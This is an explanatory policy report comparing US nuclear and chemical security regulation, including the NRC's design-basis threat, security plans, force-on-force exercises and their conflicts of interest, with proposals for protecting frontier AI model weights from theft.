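# Mandated Security Plans Against Theft of Nuclear and Chemical Materials as Precedents for Protecting AI Model Weights

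## What a security plan against theft is, and what AI developers have to protect

A security plan against theft is a document that explains how a company will stop thieves from taking something dangerous it holds. A regulator approves the plan or returns it, and later sends inspectors to check the site against it. Governments have long required such plans from companies that hold nuclear material, and from 2007 to 2023 the United States required them from chemical plants it classed as high-risk. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, now have legal duties to protect the files that hold those models.

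### Why governments do not leave security to the owner

If someone steals a drum of explosive ingredients from a chemical company and makes a bomb, the company loses the price of the drum. The people near the bomb lose far more, but the company has no commercial reason to count their losses when it sets its security budget. Suppose, with invented figures, that a theft would cost the company $100 million and everyone else $10 billion, and that the company could cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points for $50 million. The company would not buy the extra security because it would reduce its own expected losses by only $10 million, even though it would reduce everyone's combined expected losses by about $1 billion.

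Mitch, Malone and colleagues (2025), in *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI*, a study for the US research organization RAND, found that the American rules for reactors and chemical plants rest on the concern that owners will spend too little on security when the harm from an attack would fall largely on other people. More than 89 million people in the United States live or work within two miles of a high-risk chemical site. For AI, the study identifies competition as a second reason to underspend. Several companies are racing to build more capable systems, security takes time as well as money, and a developer that suspects its rivals of skimping on it has even less reason to spend. Former employees of leading developers have described a lax attitude to safety and security, which they attributed to a wish not to slow progress.

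Mitch and colleagues also present a reasonable case against regulation. Developers already have reason to protect their models, because the models are their most valuable property and a theft would embarrass them in front of customers and investors. Several developers have published frameworks promising stronger safeguards as their models grow more capable, and many have the money and engineers to secure the models without government help. Strict rules also favor rich companies over small ones, and may slow even the rich ones while competitors in China carry on.

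Developers will buy some security for commercial reasons, but they may not buy enough, because a company will rationally spend no more than it stands to lose itself from a theft. The shortfall is likely to be largest against the intelligence services of hostile states, which are expensive to keep out. The published frameworks differ in their thresholds and controls, and nothing obliges a developer to keep a voluntary promise once it becomes a commercial burden.

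It is hard to estimate how much the theft of an AI model would harm people other than its developer. Mitch and colleagues concede that AI, unlike nuclear energy, has little record of security lapses at private companies seriously harming society. They therefore conclude that anyone who expects catastrophes on a nuclear scale has grounds for strict government standards, while anyone who expects less harm may prefer certification by industry or voluntary cooperation.

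### Model weights

A neural network, the kind of program behind today's leading AI models, turns an input into an output through an enormous amount of arithmetic. Model weights are the numbers in that arithmetic that the developer's computers adjust during training. They start out close to random and end up holding what the model has learned. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough computing power can run the model.

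In an earlier study of how to secure weights, RAND (2024) explained why a thief would target them first. Training takes huge amounts of data, specialized chips and research, and the weights are the product of all that spending. The study cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, two models that have since been superseded. Running a finished model was far cheaper, at an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens, or about 750 words (tokens are the word fragments that a language model processes). At that price, GPT-4's reported training cost would pay for more than 15 trillion tokens of output.

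The thief also escapes the developer's control. Customers who use a model over the internet run it on the developer's servers, where the developer can filter requests, watch for abuse and close accounts. The developer can do none of this when a thief runs a stolen copy elsewhere. Developers also train models to refuse dangerous requests, but those refusals come from the weights, and someone who has the weights can train the model further until it stops refusing.

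To use a stolen model, a thief needs a little more than the file. RAND lists computing power to run the model and the architecture, meaning the layout of the network before training, which a thief might work out from the structure of the weights. A thief also needs people who can spread a very large model across many chips and keep it running. A state or a big technology company has all of this. A lone hacker may lack some of it but can still sell the file or post it online.

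The architecture and the training data matter too, but one reason to concentrate on the weights is that they are easier to defend. An engineer can memorize an architecture, and many colleagues need to know it to do their jobs. Much training data comes from public sources. The weights of a frontier model filled terabytes of storage even in 2024, and most employees who work with a model need its outputs, not a readable copy of the file. The file's size makes unauthorized copying easier to notice or block, though a file is still much easier to copy than a metal or a chemical. A developer cannot simply lock the weights in a vault, because customers expect the model to be online at all hours. If the developer has released the weights for anyone to download, guarding its own copy achieves nothing.

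### From hazard to penalty

Regulation of this kind usually runs in a cycle that begins with the state deciding what is dangerous and how dangerous it is. The US chemical program covered only facilities that held certain quantities of high-risk chemicals. Nuclear regulators sort material into categories and require stronger protection for material whose theft would do more harm, which the field calls a graded approach. They also give operators a description of the adversary to defend against, called the design-basis threat.

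The operator then studies its own weaknesses and writes the plan. According to Mitch and colleagues, regulators often help at this stage by supplying templates, commenting on drafts and working with a site's security managers to choose security measures. Once the regulator approves the plan, inspectors judge the site against it.

In *Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems at Nuclear Facilities* (2025), the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the Vienna body that advises governments on nuclear security, gives examples of simple questions inspectors might ask. They might ask whether the site keeps its doors and gates locked as the procedure requires, whether guards are at their posts, and whether the site has an up-to-date agreement with the outside forces that are supposed to come when it calls. Inspectors also read logs and training records and interview staff.

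A failed inspection rarely leads straight to a fine. Regulators normally give the operator a list of defects and a deadline to fix them, and save penalties for serious, repeated or willful violations. In the most serious cases, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission can suspend or revoke the license a nuclear plant needs to operate.

Letting companies certify their own security, without outside inspection, has a discouraging record in the United States. Health regulators at first relied largely on self-assessment to enforce the rules for patient data. When they began auditing a sample of organizations, they found that many lacked basic safeguards. The Defense Department let contractors vouch for their own cybersecurity, but audits in 2019 found missing multifactor authentication (a second proof of identity at login) and poorly protected government information. The department now requires outside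 assessments of many contractors. These cases involve data rather than explosives or uranium, which if anything makes them closer to the case of AI.

Inspection depends on having enough inspectors. The health regulator was at one point down to 60 investigators for more than a million covered organizations. Frontier developers are few, so a regulator could examine each one closely if it could hire people who understand the systems.

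Mitch and colleagues sketch such a cycle for AI, as one of four options. Developers would register their models and report how much computing went into training. Those with models trained using more than 10^26 arithmetic operations would fall into the top tier and have to write plans for defense against nation-states. An institute in the Commerce Department would approve the plans, inspect the developers and order corrections. Fines would start at $100,000 for lapses such as late incident reports and at $10 million for systemic failures, and the institute could halt training or deployment. The sketch draws on what regulators elsewhere do, but the study could not establish which regimes produce the best security, because there is little public data on how secure the covered companies are.

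### Prescriptive rules and performance standards

A regulator can write a prescriptive rule that tells an operator what to build, such as an eight-foot fence around the site. Or it can set a performance standard, which requires a result, such as keeping unauthorized people away from the material, and lets the operator decide how to achieve it.

Prescriptive rules are easy to understand and enforce because inspectors can check specific requirements, such as the height of a fence. But an organization can easily satisfy them without being secure. One expert told Mitch and colleagues that organizations under such rules may tick the boxes and assume the job is done. The rules can also suit a site badly. If a university keeps dangerous chemicals in one laboratory on an open campus, fencing the campus would be absurd, but good locks and access checks at that one building might work well.

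Performance standards are easy to apply to the campus, but they require expertise from both the operator and the regulator. The operator needs people who can analyze threats and justify their choices, which small companies often lack. The regulator needs people who can judge those justifications, and two auditors may disagree about how much security is enough. Plans matter so much under performance standards because a company free to choose its own measures may choose cheap ones, and reviewing the plan lets the regulator object before anyone relies on them.

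Under IAEA guidance, a prescriptive check is typically enough for targets whose loss would do less harm, while sites with the most dangerous material call for a performance-based evaluation or a mixture of the two. The IAEA reasons that a prescriptive check shows whether a site complies with the rules, but much less about whether its defenses would work. A mixed evaluation starts with the prescriptive check, since there is little point in staging a mock attack on a site with a basic fault such as a broken lock.

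For AI, Mitch and colleagues also propose combining fixed baseline controls for everyone with additional performance standards for the most powerful models. Their example of such a standard is preventing sophisticated state attackers from reaching, copying or altering the weights. That goal is clear, but an inspector cannot verify it by simple measurement.

### Detect, delay, respond

Nuclear engineers call measures against theft and sabotage "physical protection". To judge whether these measures would work, they divide them into three functions: detection, delay and response. Detection begins when a sensor or guard notices something and ends only when someone confirms that the alarm is real. Delay is whatever slows the thief, such as walls, locks and vault doors. Response is the arrival of people who can stop the thief.

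*Evaluation of Physical Protection Systems* (Matter, 2007), part of a training course from the US weapons laboratory Sandia, gives the standard measure of a system's effectiveness, which is the probability of interruption multiplied by the probability of neutralization. Interruption means that enough guards arrive before the thieves finish, and neutralization means that those guards then defeat them. If guards interrupt 90 percent of attacks and win 80 percent of those encounters, effectiveness is 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72, and 28 percent of attacks succeed.

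The first of the two numbers depends on timing. An alarm counts toward interruption only if the thief still needs more time to finish than the guards need to arrive. Matter calls the last alarm on a thief's route that meets this test the critical detection point. Take an invented site where guards need five minutes:

| Alarm on the thief's route | Chance of detecting the thief | Time the thief still needs | Can the guards arrive in time? |
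|---|---|---|---|
| Fence | 0.50 | 10 minutes | Yes |
| Outer door | 0.80 | 6 minutes | Yes |
| Vault | 0.95 | 2 minutes | No |

The vault has the best sensor on the site, but it doesn't help stop the theft, because guards responding to its alarm would arrive three minutes after the thief had left. Only the fence and door alarms can bring the guards in time. If those two alarms work independently, the thief gets past both undetected with probability 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1, so at least one detects the thief with probability 0.9, the figure used above.

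If the guards take seven minutes instead of five, the door alarm also comes too late. The probability of interruption falls to 0.5 and effectiveness falls from 0.72 to 0.40, although every sensor works exactly as before. If the guards still take five minutes but a new vault door takes four minutes longer to break after its alarm sounds, the vault alarm leaves them six minutes to arrive. The probability of interruption then rises to 0.995, and effectiveness reaches about 0.80. Adding the same four minutes of delay outside the fence, before any sensor, would have gained nothing, because only delay after the first detection helps the response, according to an IAEA design handbook.

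A site has many routes, and a competent thief looks for the worst-defended one. Analysts therefore rate the whole system by its weakest route.

The formula is more useful as a way of thinking than as a source of exact figures. Matter's own slides describe one common use of it as "now-discredited". In that use, analysts take the probability of interruption from a model of the route and multiply it by a probability of neutralization based on a crude count of fighters, weapons and arrival times. The course kept the method because it was quick to teach. The IAEA handbook still lists multiplication as an option but notes the drawback that it starts the fight at the critical detection point, often right beside the target, when in reality an earlier alarm would probably have alerted the guards. Analysts can instead estimate effectiveness directly by playing out a detailed attack from start to finish,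 at a table, on a computer or with people on the ground.

The formula works poorly for insiders, people with authorized access who steal or help an outside thief. A locked door does not delay someone with the key, and a guard supervisor may be able to order a guard to let a vehicle through without a search. The Sandia course had its students analyze insiders separately, using worksheets instead of the route software. The IAEA's 2025 guidance likewise leaves computer security to other publications, except where hackers support a physical attack, for instance by feeding false pictures to the alarm station. An AI developer has to worry most about insiders and hackers, so it can use the nuclear field's principle of timely detection but will have to find its own figures for delay and response.

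## The threat that US nuclear facilities must be able to defeat

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses civilian nuclear reactors in the United States, the plants that make their fuel, and other holders of nuclear material. Its security rules, in Title 10, Part 73 of the Code of Federal Regulations (10 CFR Part 73), describe the attackers that a license holder, or licensee, must be able to defeat. Which attackers a licensee must be able to defeat depends on what its site holds.

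### How the NRC ranks material

The NRC sorts plutonium and enriched uranium into three categories. Category I, the most dangerous, consists of at least 5 kilograms of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 20 percent or more, or at least 2 kilograms of either plutonium or uranium-233.

A company that holds a mixture adds it up with a formula, which the NRC's *Formula quantity* page gives as:

grams = grams of U-235 + 2.5 × (grams of U-233 + grams of plutonium)

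A total of 5,000 or more is a "formula quantity" and puts the site in Category I. Suppose a company has 2,000 grams of U-235 in highly enriched uranium and 1,300 grams of plutonium. Neither amount would reach the threshold alone, but the total is 2,000 + 2.5 × 1,300 = 5,250, so the company must meet the strictest rules. If it shipped 110 grams of the plutonium elsewhere, the total would fall to 4,975 and the site would drop to Category II.

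The formula uses a factor of 2.5 because a bomb needs less plutonium than uranium. It counts only the U-235 in uranium, so 5 kilograms of U-235 at 20 percent enrichment is contained in 25 kilograms of uranium. Uranium enriched to less than 20 percent never reaches Category I, no matter how much a company has.

Category II begins at 1 kilogram of U-235 in highly enriched uranium or 500 grams of plutonium, and Category III at about 15 grams of either. Both categories also include larger amounts of less enriched uranium. An international treaty on physical protection ranks material similarly.

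Under § 73.20, a company with a formula quantity must design its security to defeat two design-basis threats, one for theft and one for sabotage. The theft threat applies only to formula quantities. Holders of smaller amounts must control access to the material and detect its removal, but they don't have to be ready for a military-style raid to steal it.

### Two threats, nearly the same attackers

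*§ 73.1 Purpose and scope*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations (eCFR), describes two threats. The first is radiological sabotage, an attack meant to release radiation. The second is theft or diversion of a formula quantity of nuclear material, where diversion usually means removal by people already entrusted with the material. Generally, power reactors must defend against sabotage, and fuel plants with Category I material must defend against both threats.

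| Part of the threat | What the licensee must be ready for |
|---|---|
| Form of attack | Violent assault, stealth or deception, by one group, several groups, individuals or a mixture, through one or more entry points |
| Attackers | Dedicated people with military training and skills, willing to kill or be killed, who know which equipment or locations to go for |
| Inside help | Someone who passes on information, or who opens doors, disables alarms or joins the attack |
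| Weapons | Hand-held automatic weapons with silencers and long-range accuracy |
| Equipment | Explosives and incapacitating agents that attackers can carry |
| Vehicles | Land vehicles and boats for transport, and bombs on either, possibly combined with an assault |
| Other | An internal threat, and a cyberattack |

The two lists match almost word for word, although a saboteur only has to wreck the equipment and a thief has to get out with the material.

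Some licensees have fewer threats to plan for. Certain holders of nuclear material outside the fuel industry don't have to plan for attackers' vehicles or vehicle bombs, and operators that store spent fuel under the general license for reactor sites don't have to plan for bombs on boats.

The public text describes gunmen in much more detail than hackers. The whole entry for hacking is "A cyber attack", and the separate entry for insiders is "An internal threat". These are the two threats an AI developer would most want a regulator to describe in detail.

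### What the public cannot read

Section 73.1 is public, but it does not give the number of attackers, their exact weapons or the size of the vehicle bomb. The NRC keeps such details in "adversary characteristics documents", according to its *Design Basis Threat* (2007), the final rule that set most of the present text. These documents contain classified material or Safeguards Information, a category of sensitive but unclassified information about nuclear security. Only people with clearance and a need to know may read them.

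Dividing the threat description between public text and secret documents also makes it easier to update. The NRC has reviewed the threat periodically since 1979, together with intelligence and law enforcement agencies. If they identify a new weapon during a review, the NRC can revise the secret documents without a public rulemaking, as long as the change fits within the public text. The 2007 rule widened that text to leave room for such changes. It replaced a list of weapons "up to and including" certain types with one that merely "includes" them, and dropped the phrase "several persons" from the description of the attacking force.

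The drawback is that outsiders cannot judge whether the force is large enough. They can challenge the kinds of attack on the list and how the NRC chose them, as they did after 2001.

### From hand-held weapons to boat bombs

The NRC's first version of the threat, in 1977, covered sabotage of reactors by people with hand-held weapons and perhaps inside information. In 1994 the commission added vehicle bombs, after an intruder got into a nuclear plant and terrorists bombed the World Trade Center. In response to the attacks of September 11, 2001, it issued a series of orders, including one in April 2003 that required reactors and Category I fuel plants to prepare for a stronger adversary. Licensees had to add guards, patrols and barriers, check vehicles farther from the plant, and screen employees more thoroughly.

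In the Energy Policy Act of 2005, Congress then required the NRC to put the matter through a public rulemaking and to consider 12 factors, including suicide attacks, large coordinated teams, help from several employees, large explosives, and threats by water and air. The law did not require the commission to adopt any of the factors.

The 2007 rule adopted many of them. It added attacks by boat, bombs carried on boats, attacks by several groups at once and cyberattack, and it allowed for more than one insider helping the attackers. The NRC received 919 comments on the draft, and about 820 of them concerned "beamhenges", shields of steel beams and cables that would stand around a plant to stop an aircraft. The commission rejected the shields.

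The NRC described how it set the number of attackers but did not disclose the number. Analysts studied the size of terrorist groups in hundreds of attacks over several years, including the rare very large ones. They also studied the few known attacks on protected facilities and terrorists' training manuals. Other federal agencies commented on the result. The NRC did not base the number on the worst case, reasoning that there is no limit to the attacks one can imagine.

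Some commenters wanted plants to be able to defeat a force comparable to the 19 hijackers of September 11. The NRC answered that the government's own terrorism report listed four separate hijackings, which would average about five attackers each. But the FBI had counted a single act by four coordinated teams. Even with complete information about an attack, analysts can disagree about how many attackers it involved, and that number affects how many guards a plant has to hire.

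The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, reviewed the process in March 2006. It found the NRC's approach generally sound, but objected that the threat analysts had sought the industry's views on a draft and then changed some of their recommendations in line with those views. The GAO said this created the appearance that the NRC had based the changes on what companies thought they could feasibly defend against rather than on the terrorist threat. The commissioners had also dropped some weapons that the staff recommended, without explicit criteria for what a private guard force should have to face. The GAO advised the NRC to write down such criteria and to have a different office collect the industry's comments.

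The GAO did not show that lobbying had led to a weak definition of the threat, and regulators do need to hear what companies know about their sites. But because the details are secret, the public has to trust the procedure, and that is harder when the same analyst assesses the threat and negotiates with the companies that must defend against it.

### Aircraft and the limits of a private guard force

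The NRC left aircraft out of the threat in 2007 because, in its view, active defense against them requires military weapons, such as ground-based missiles, which a private guard force cannot reasonably be expected to provide. The commission instead relied on airport screening and the armed forces to prevent an attack, and on measures inside the plants to limit the damage if one succeeded.

The state of New York and two advocacy groups, Public Citizen and San Luis Obispo Mothers for Peace, went to court. In its brief, Public Citizen argued that the NRC had never adequately explained how it decides what a private force can reasonably defend against, and that the word "reasonably" brought cost into that decision. Earlier court rulings had barred the NRC from considering cost when it decides what adequate protection of the public requires, though it may consider cost for measures beyond that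 minimum.

The NRC won *Public Citizen v. NRC* (2009) in the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. The majority found that the commission had long considered both whether a threat was credible and whether private guards could fight it. Guards can shoot at attackers who arrive by truck, but a hijacked airliner works like a missile, and no attackers survive the impact for guards to fight. The majority also accepted that the NRC may rely on other agencies for part of a plant's protection and may use secret information in writing the rule.

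The majority held that the standard rested on practicality and on the proper division of labor between companies and government, not on cost. It mentioned the difficulty of housing a private "standing army" at a plant. The distinction between practicality and cost is weak, since a company with enough money could house many more guards.

Judge Sidney Thomas agreed with the majority that the private-force standard was lawful but would have ruled against the NRC on aircraft. The commission said its own engineering studies had found a low likelihood that an air attack would both damage a reactor core and release dangerous radioactivity. Thomas objected that all the studies in the court record contradicted this, at least for some plants, and that one had concluded that even a small plane could damage a core. The NRC later required designers of new reactors to assess the impact of a large airliner,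 but as an additional margin of safety and not as part of the design-basis threat.

The case shows that the threat in § 73.1 is partly a forecast of who might attack and partly a division of responsibility. Licensees must defend against the attackers that private guards can fight, and the government handles the rest. A credible danger can therefore fall outside the threat because the government is responsible for it.

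### Enemies of the United States

An older rule sets a similar limit for hostile states. Under the NRC's *§ 50.13 Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States*, a company applying for a reactor license does not have to provide design features or other measures specifically against attack or sabotage by an enemy of the country, whether "a foreign government or other person".

The rule dates from a dispute in the 1960s over whether reactors near Cuba needed protection against missiles. The NRC's predecessor, the Atomic Energy Commission, refused to require it, reasoning that no reactor design could practicably withstand the full range of modern weapons and that protecting the country from foreign attack was the job of the armed forces and internal security agencies. It described the danger as "a risk that is shared by the nation as a whole". A federal appeals court upheld the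 rule in 1968.

Read literally, the exclusion could excuse companies from defending against many terrorists, since they would count as enemies of the United States. The nuclear industry made that argument against the vehicle-bomb requirement in 1994, and the NRC rejected it because a company can build a vehicle barrier, even though it cannot stop a missile. The NRC rejected the argument again in 2007. According to the Ninth Circuit, it explained that the design-basis threat concerns attackers' capabilities, not their nationality or sponsor. A reactor's guards would therefore have to be able to stop even a foreign government's squad armed with rifles and a truck bomb, provided the squad was no stronger than the secret documents specify.

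The NRC has repeated the exclusion for reactors licensed under newer procedures, in *§ 52.10 Attacks and destructive acts*, and for advanced designs, in *§ 53.110*. It has not done the same for fuel plants. Section 50.13 applies to "production or utilization" facilities, a legal category that includes reactors, but plants that make fuel from highly enriched uranium generally hold licenses under Part 70, which appears to have no equivalent clause. The difference is small in practice because the NRC applied the private-force standard to theft as well as sabotage, so fuel plants don't have to be able to defeat an army either.

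In 2026 the NRC described the design-basis threat as focused on non-state actors, which is consistent with the private-force standard. This focus makes the design-basis threat an awkward model for AI developers, because the most capable likely thieves of model weights are foreign intelligence services.

### The plans

A licensee turns the threat into plans for its own site. An operating power reactor needs four:

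- The physical security plan covers barriers, access control, searches, alarms and armed guards.
- The training and qualification plan sets out how the company selects, trains, equips and tests its security staff.
- The safeguards contingency plan assigns people their tasks in an attack or other security emergency.
- The cybersecurity plan, under § 73.54, covers the computers and networks that the plant needs for safety, security and emergency preparedness.

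Category I fuel plants also need the first three. Section 73.54 applies to power reactors, even though the theft threat in § 73.1 includes a cyberattack.

The NRC reviews and approves a new applicant's physical security plan. An existing licensee can make some changes to its plans without prior approval, and inspectors later check whether the changed measures are adequate. The inspection includes a mock attack, known as a force-on-force exercise.

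The cybersecurity plan must protect a plant's systems against attacks up to and including the design-basis threat. Licensees can follow either of two approved guides, one from the NRC and one from the industry. The main concern is that an attacker might disable an alarm or interfere with a safety system, whereas an AI developer worries mainly that someone will copy a file. The closest match in Part 73 to that second concern is its rules for Safeguards Information, a category that includes the secret details of the threat. Licensees may store that information only on standalone computers, and must use NRC-approved technology to send or discuss it over a phone line.

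Separate rules cover insiders. Before workers can move around a reactor site without an escort, the company must verify their identity, check their criminal and credit history, and have them psychologically assessed. Supervisors and colleagues then watch for worrying changes in behavior, and workers take drug and alcohol tests. These measures don't depend on what an insider might want to steal, so an AI company could adopt many of them, subject to employment and privacy law.

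### The rewriting of the rules

The NRC is now revising much of this. In May 2025 President Trump signed Executive Order 14300, directing the commission to overhaul its regulations and make its security rules less burdensome and "responsive to credible risks". *NRC ends work on three proposed rules for securing spent fuel* (Nuclear News, 2026) reports that in February 2026 the commission abandoned three unfinished security rules for spent fuel and a future waste repository, citing the change in priorities under the order among other reasons. The commission had proposed one of the rules in December 2007.

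The main proposal came in June 2026. The NRC (2026) would replace many prescriptive requirements with performance standards, and the account it published with the proposal lists no change to § 73.1. Reactors would still have to protect against the same design-basis threat, but with more freedom in how they do it:

| Subject | Current rule | Proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Standard of protection | "High assurance" | "Reasonable assurance" |
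| Armed responders at a reactor | At least ten | A number the licensee determines |
| Who responds | The licensee's own force | Police or other outside forces may do part or all of it |
| Tactical drills at a reactor | Four a year | Two a year |
| Each guard's part in a full mock attack | Once a year | Once every three years |
| Review of the security program | Every 24 months | At intervals based on risk |

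The change in the standard of protection may be mostly a change of wording, because the commission decided in 2016 that the two phrases meant the same thing in practice. Letting licensees rely on the police could matter much more. A licensee that wanted to depend on outside forces alone would need the commission's approval and a site analysis showing that the arrangement works. Police usually have farther to travel than on-site guards, so a site that replaced its guards with police would need stronger barriers, earlier detection, or a reactor that is very hard to damage.

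The proposal is partly meant to benefit reactors of that last kind. A site would be exempt from most of the physical security rule if its licensee's analysis showed that attackers as capable as the design-basis threat could not cause a release of radiation above set limits, even if no guards or operators tried to stop them. Some stores of spent fuel away from a working reactor could also switch to a rule that does not involve the design-basis threat.

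Some of the proposed changes would add requirements. The NRC wrote its requirements for Category II material in 1979. After 2001 it ordered extra security at fuel plants with Category I and Category III material, but it wrote no such measures for Category II because only research reactors then held Category II quantities. Some new reactor designs will use uranium enriched to just under 20 percent, which can put their fuel suppliers in Category II. The proposal would require these suppliers' sites to detect intruders promptly, delay theft of the material in bulk, and have extra measures ready when equipment fails.

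The NRC would cut about 19 percent of the computer security controls in its reactor guide, to focus on safety and security instead of general good practice. It would also drop a separate procedure for reporting cyberattacks, which no licensee has ever used. Staff could view Safeguards Information from networked computers, through a system meant to keep the documents off unapproved machines. The NRC considers the current restrictions a poor fit for a threat that centers on non-state actors, but a regulator worried about foreign intelligence services might well keep them.

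The NRC estimates that the whole proposal, which also covers drug testing and work hours, would save between $561 million and $1.01 billion over 30 years, depending on the discount rate. Nearly all of the savings would go to industry. NRC chairman Ho Nieh said in the press release announcing the plan (2026) that the old rules reflected past threats and technologies, and that the new ones would remove burdens without compromising security. The Union of Concerned Scientists, a long-standing critic of the NRC, accused it in *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) of simply trying to save reactor owners money, at the risk of attacks that could cause meltdowns.

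The NRC reasonably argues that a fixed number of guards makes little sense for reactors of very different designs. Its case for fewer drills is weaker for new plants, because it relies on the mature training programs and good record of existing reactors, and a new operator has no record. The commission recognized this problem and asked the public whether to limit the reductions in drills to experienced operators.

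Comments closed on July 27, 2026. In October, the NRC completed its first major change to reactor rules under the executive order, a rule on licensing reactor designs (gHale, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd*, 2026). The security proposal was still not final then, so the requirement for ten armed responders remained in force.

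## Mock attacks on nuclear sites, and the 2012 break-in at Y-12

Besides reviewing security plans, the NRC tests them with mock attacks, called force-on-force exercises. In 2005 Congress required the NRC to hold these exercises at least once every three years, simulate the design-basis threat as fully as practicable, and reduce conflicts of interest that could influence the result. Before September 2001, each plant had an exercise only about once every eight years, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Force-on-Force Security Inspections*.

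### How an exercise runs

In 2025 an inspection took two separate weeks at the site. During the first, inspectors toured the plant, studied its written defense strategy and used a model of the site to play out attacks. They then wrote attack scenarios aimed at possible weak points, with advice from the US Special Operations Command. The mock attackers had about two weeks to plan and rehearse. Meanwhile, plant staff prepared instructions for the referees, known as controllers, and could object to any part of a scenario that they thought was unrealistic or beyond the design-basis threat.

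The mock attack came in the second week. At a reactor, the attackers try to reach and pretend to destroy a "target set", the smallest combination of equipment and operator actions whose loss would probably damage the reactor core or the spent fuel. At the two US fuel plants that hold Category I material, the attackers may also try to steal it. A second set of guards fights the attackers while the plant's normal guard force stays on duty. Both sides fire blanks and wear laser gear that registers hits.

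NRC staff wrote in early 2026 that two teams play the attackers in mock attacks on power reactors. The Nuclear Energy Institute (NEI), the industry's trade association, manages one team, and the power companies Entergy and NextEra manage the other. NRC inspectors and the military advisers supervise both.

The NRC warns plants before a mock attack, partly for safety and partly because they need time to schedule two sets of guards. In 2006 it gave ten weeks' notice. The Project On Government Oversight (POGO), a watchdog group in Washington, has criticized this practice. *Testimony of POGO's Danielle Brian before House Subcommittee on National Security* objected that the warning gave guards ample time to prepare, and that they could tell to within minutes when an attack would begin. The exercises therefore test how well a plant defends itself when it expects an attack, and it may do worse without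 warning.

### What counts as failure

The NRC's *Report to Congress on the Security Inspection Program for Commercial Power Reactors* for 2025, the latest edition, sorts exercises by outcome:

| Outcome | What it means at a reactor | Exercises in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Effective | The guards protected the target set | 30 |
| Marginal | The attackers destroyed part of the target set | 1 |
| Ineffective | The attackers destroyed all of it | 2 |
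| Indeterminate | The exercise went too badly wrong for anyone to judge the result | 0 |

Bad weather and a government shutdown canceled three more exercises.

When a plant fails a mock attack exercise, the inspectors check that it has entered the weaknesses in its corrective-action program, but it can finish the repairs after they leave. Where appropriate, the plant also takes temporary "compensatory measures" while it works on a lasting solution. These might include extra armed guards or additional physical and computer security, according to an NRC letter to Congress reported by RadWaste Monitor.

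The NRC rated every ineffective exercise from 2018 to 2025 as a "Green" finding, meaning it had very low security significance. That label is strange for an exercise in which mock attackers simulated destroying everything they needed to damage a reactor core. NRC staff point out that time-outs and simulated weapons can distort the result, which is a fair reason for caution about a single loss, but a reader who saw only the color would not know that the guards had lost.

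### What routine inspections miss

Only 18 of the 162 security inspections that the NRC carried out in 2025 were force-on-force inspections, which include mock attacks. In the rest, inspectors looked at matters such as access control, alarm maintenance, training, drug testing and changes to security plans. According to the NRC's *Recommendations for Revising the Security Baseline Inspection Program* (2026), a force-on-force inspection nominally took 393 hours of inspectors' time, compared with seven for a review of changes to a plant's security plans.

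Inspectors completed 53 of those plan reviews at power plants in 2025 and found nothing wrong. Force-on-force inspections led to five findings. Cybersecurity inspections, which the NRC added to its routine program only in 2022, led to 41, about two-thirds of all findings at power plants. Inspectors spend much longer on mock attacks than on plan reviews, so these counts don't prove that mock attacks are the better method.

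The experience of NRC staff is better evidence. They reported in 2026 that exercises still revealed weaknesses that inspectors could not readily see in security plans, even at plants that had already held several. For instance, after watching exercises, inspectors advised plants to change how guards move and identify targets to reduce the risk of guards shooting one another, which their positions in a plan may not reveal.

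### Fewer failures since 2001

Plants did much worse in the program that ran from 1991 to 2001. By 1998 the NRC had tested 57 plants, and 27 of them (47 percent) had failed to stop the mock attackers from simulating a meltdown, according to *The NRC is Regulating Nuclear Security like it's September 10, 2001* (Lyman, 2026). Edwin Lyman, who directs nuclear power safety at the Union of Concerned Scientists, adds that the owners had strengthened their security before the tests.

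In 2025 the guards lost 2 of 33 exercises, or 6 percent. That rate is not directly comparable to Lyman's, which counts plants instead of exercises. If the two losses happened at different sites, 2 of the 18 sites inspected failed, or 11 percent, which is still less than a quarter of Lyman's rate. From 2018 to 2025 the NRC recorded eight ineffective exercises, with never more than two in a year.

The improvement is probably real, because the attackers also got better. The NRC's inspector general found that the industry supplied the attackers in the old program, though Lyman writes that the NRC did. Some of these attackers were guards from the plant being tested, and others were police officers or guards from other plants. Since 2004 the attackers have trained to NRC standards and simulated a tougher design-basis threat.

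The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Nuclear Plant Security Report for 2012* questioned whether the defenders' 98 percent success rate in that year's mock attacks would hold against attackers who gave no notice and could come in any number. But it also took the year's one failure as a sign that the tests were worth running, since a test that nobody ever fails may be too easy.

### One company on both sides

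In 2004 NEI hired the security company Wackenhut to supply the mock attackers. Wackenhut also supplied the guards at about half of US nuclear plants, so in many exercises its employees would attack their own colleagues. POGO called this a "blatant conflict of interest" and told the NRC's chairman that nobody would trust the results, however closely the agency watched.

The NRC had considered other arrangements. Its staff estimated that an in-house team would require about 40 new employees, and the commission wanted attackers ready by October 2004. The Energy Department had offered to provide a team, but the staff left the offer out of the options paper they sent to the commissioners, according to the NRC Office of the Inspector General's *NRC's Oversight of the Force-on-Force Program* (2006). The inspector general thought the offer was viable, although the department would probably have hired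 a Wackenhut subsidiary. The industry had opposed a single permanent team because the team might become so skilled that it exceeded the design-basis threat.

NEI answered the criticism with three commitments. The manager of the attackers would report directly to Wackenhut's chief executive rather than to the head of its nuclear guard business. The team would include guards from competitors' sites, and nobody would attack their own plant. NRC officials replied that the agency controlled the exercises and judged the results. NRC contractors followed the attackers, and inspectors knew how long each guard should take to reach each position, so they would notice if a guard arrived suspiciously early. One commissioner pointed out that the old program, in which plants sometimes supplied their own attackers, had been worse.

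The inspector general found these steps reasonable and saw no cheating at the three exercises the office attended. But the commitments were voluntary, the NRC could not enforce them, and no one could guarantee that the two halves of Wackenhut never exchanged information. The exercise schedule also reached more people than necessary. One plant's operator tried to find out the date of its exercise early, and an employee on loan to NEI may have passed it on. In March 2006, the manager of the attackers moved to another operations job at Wackenhut.

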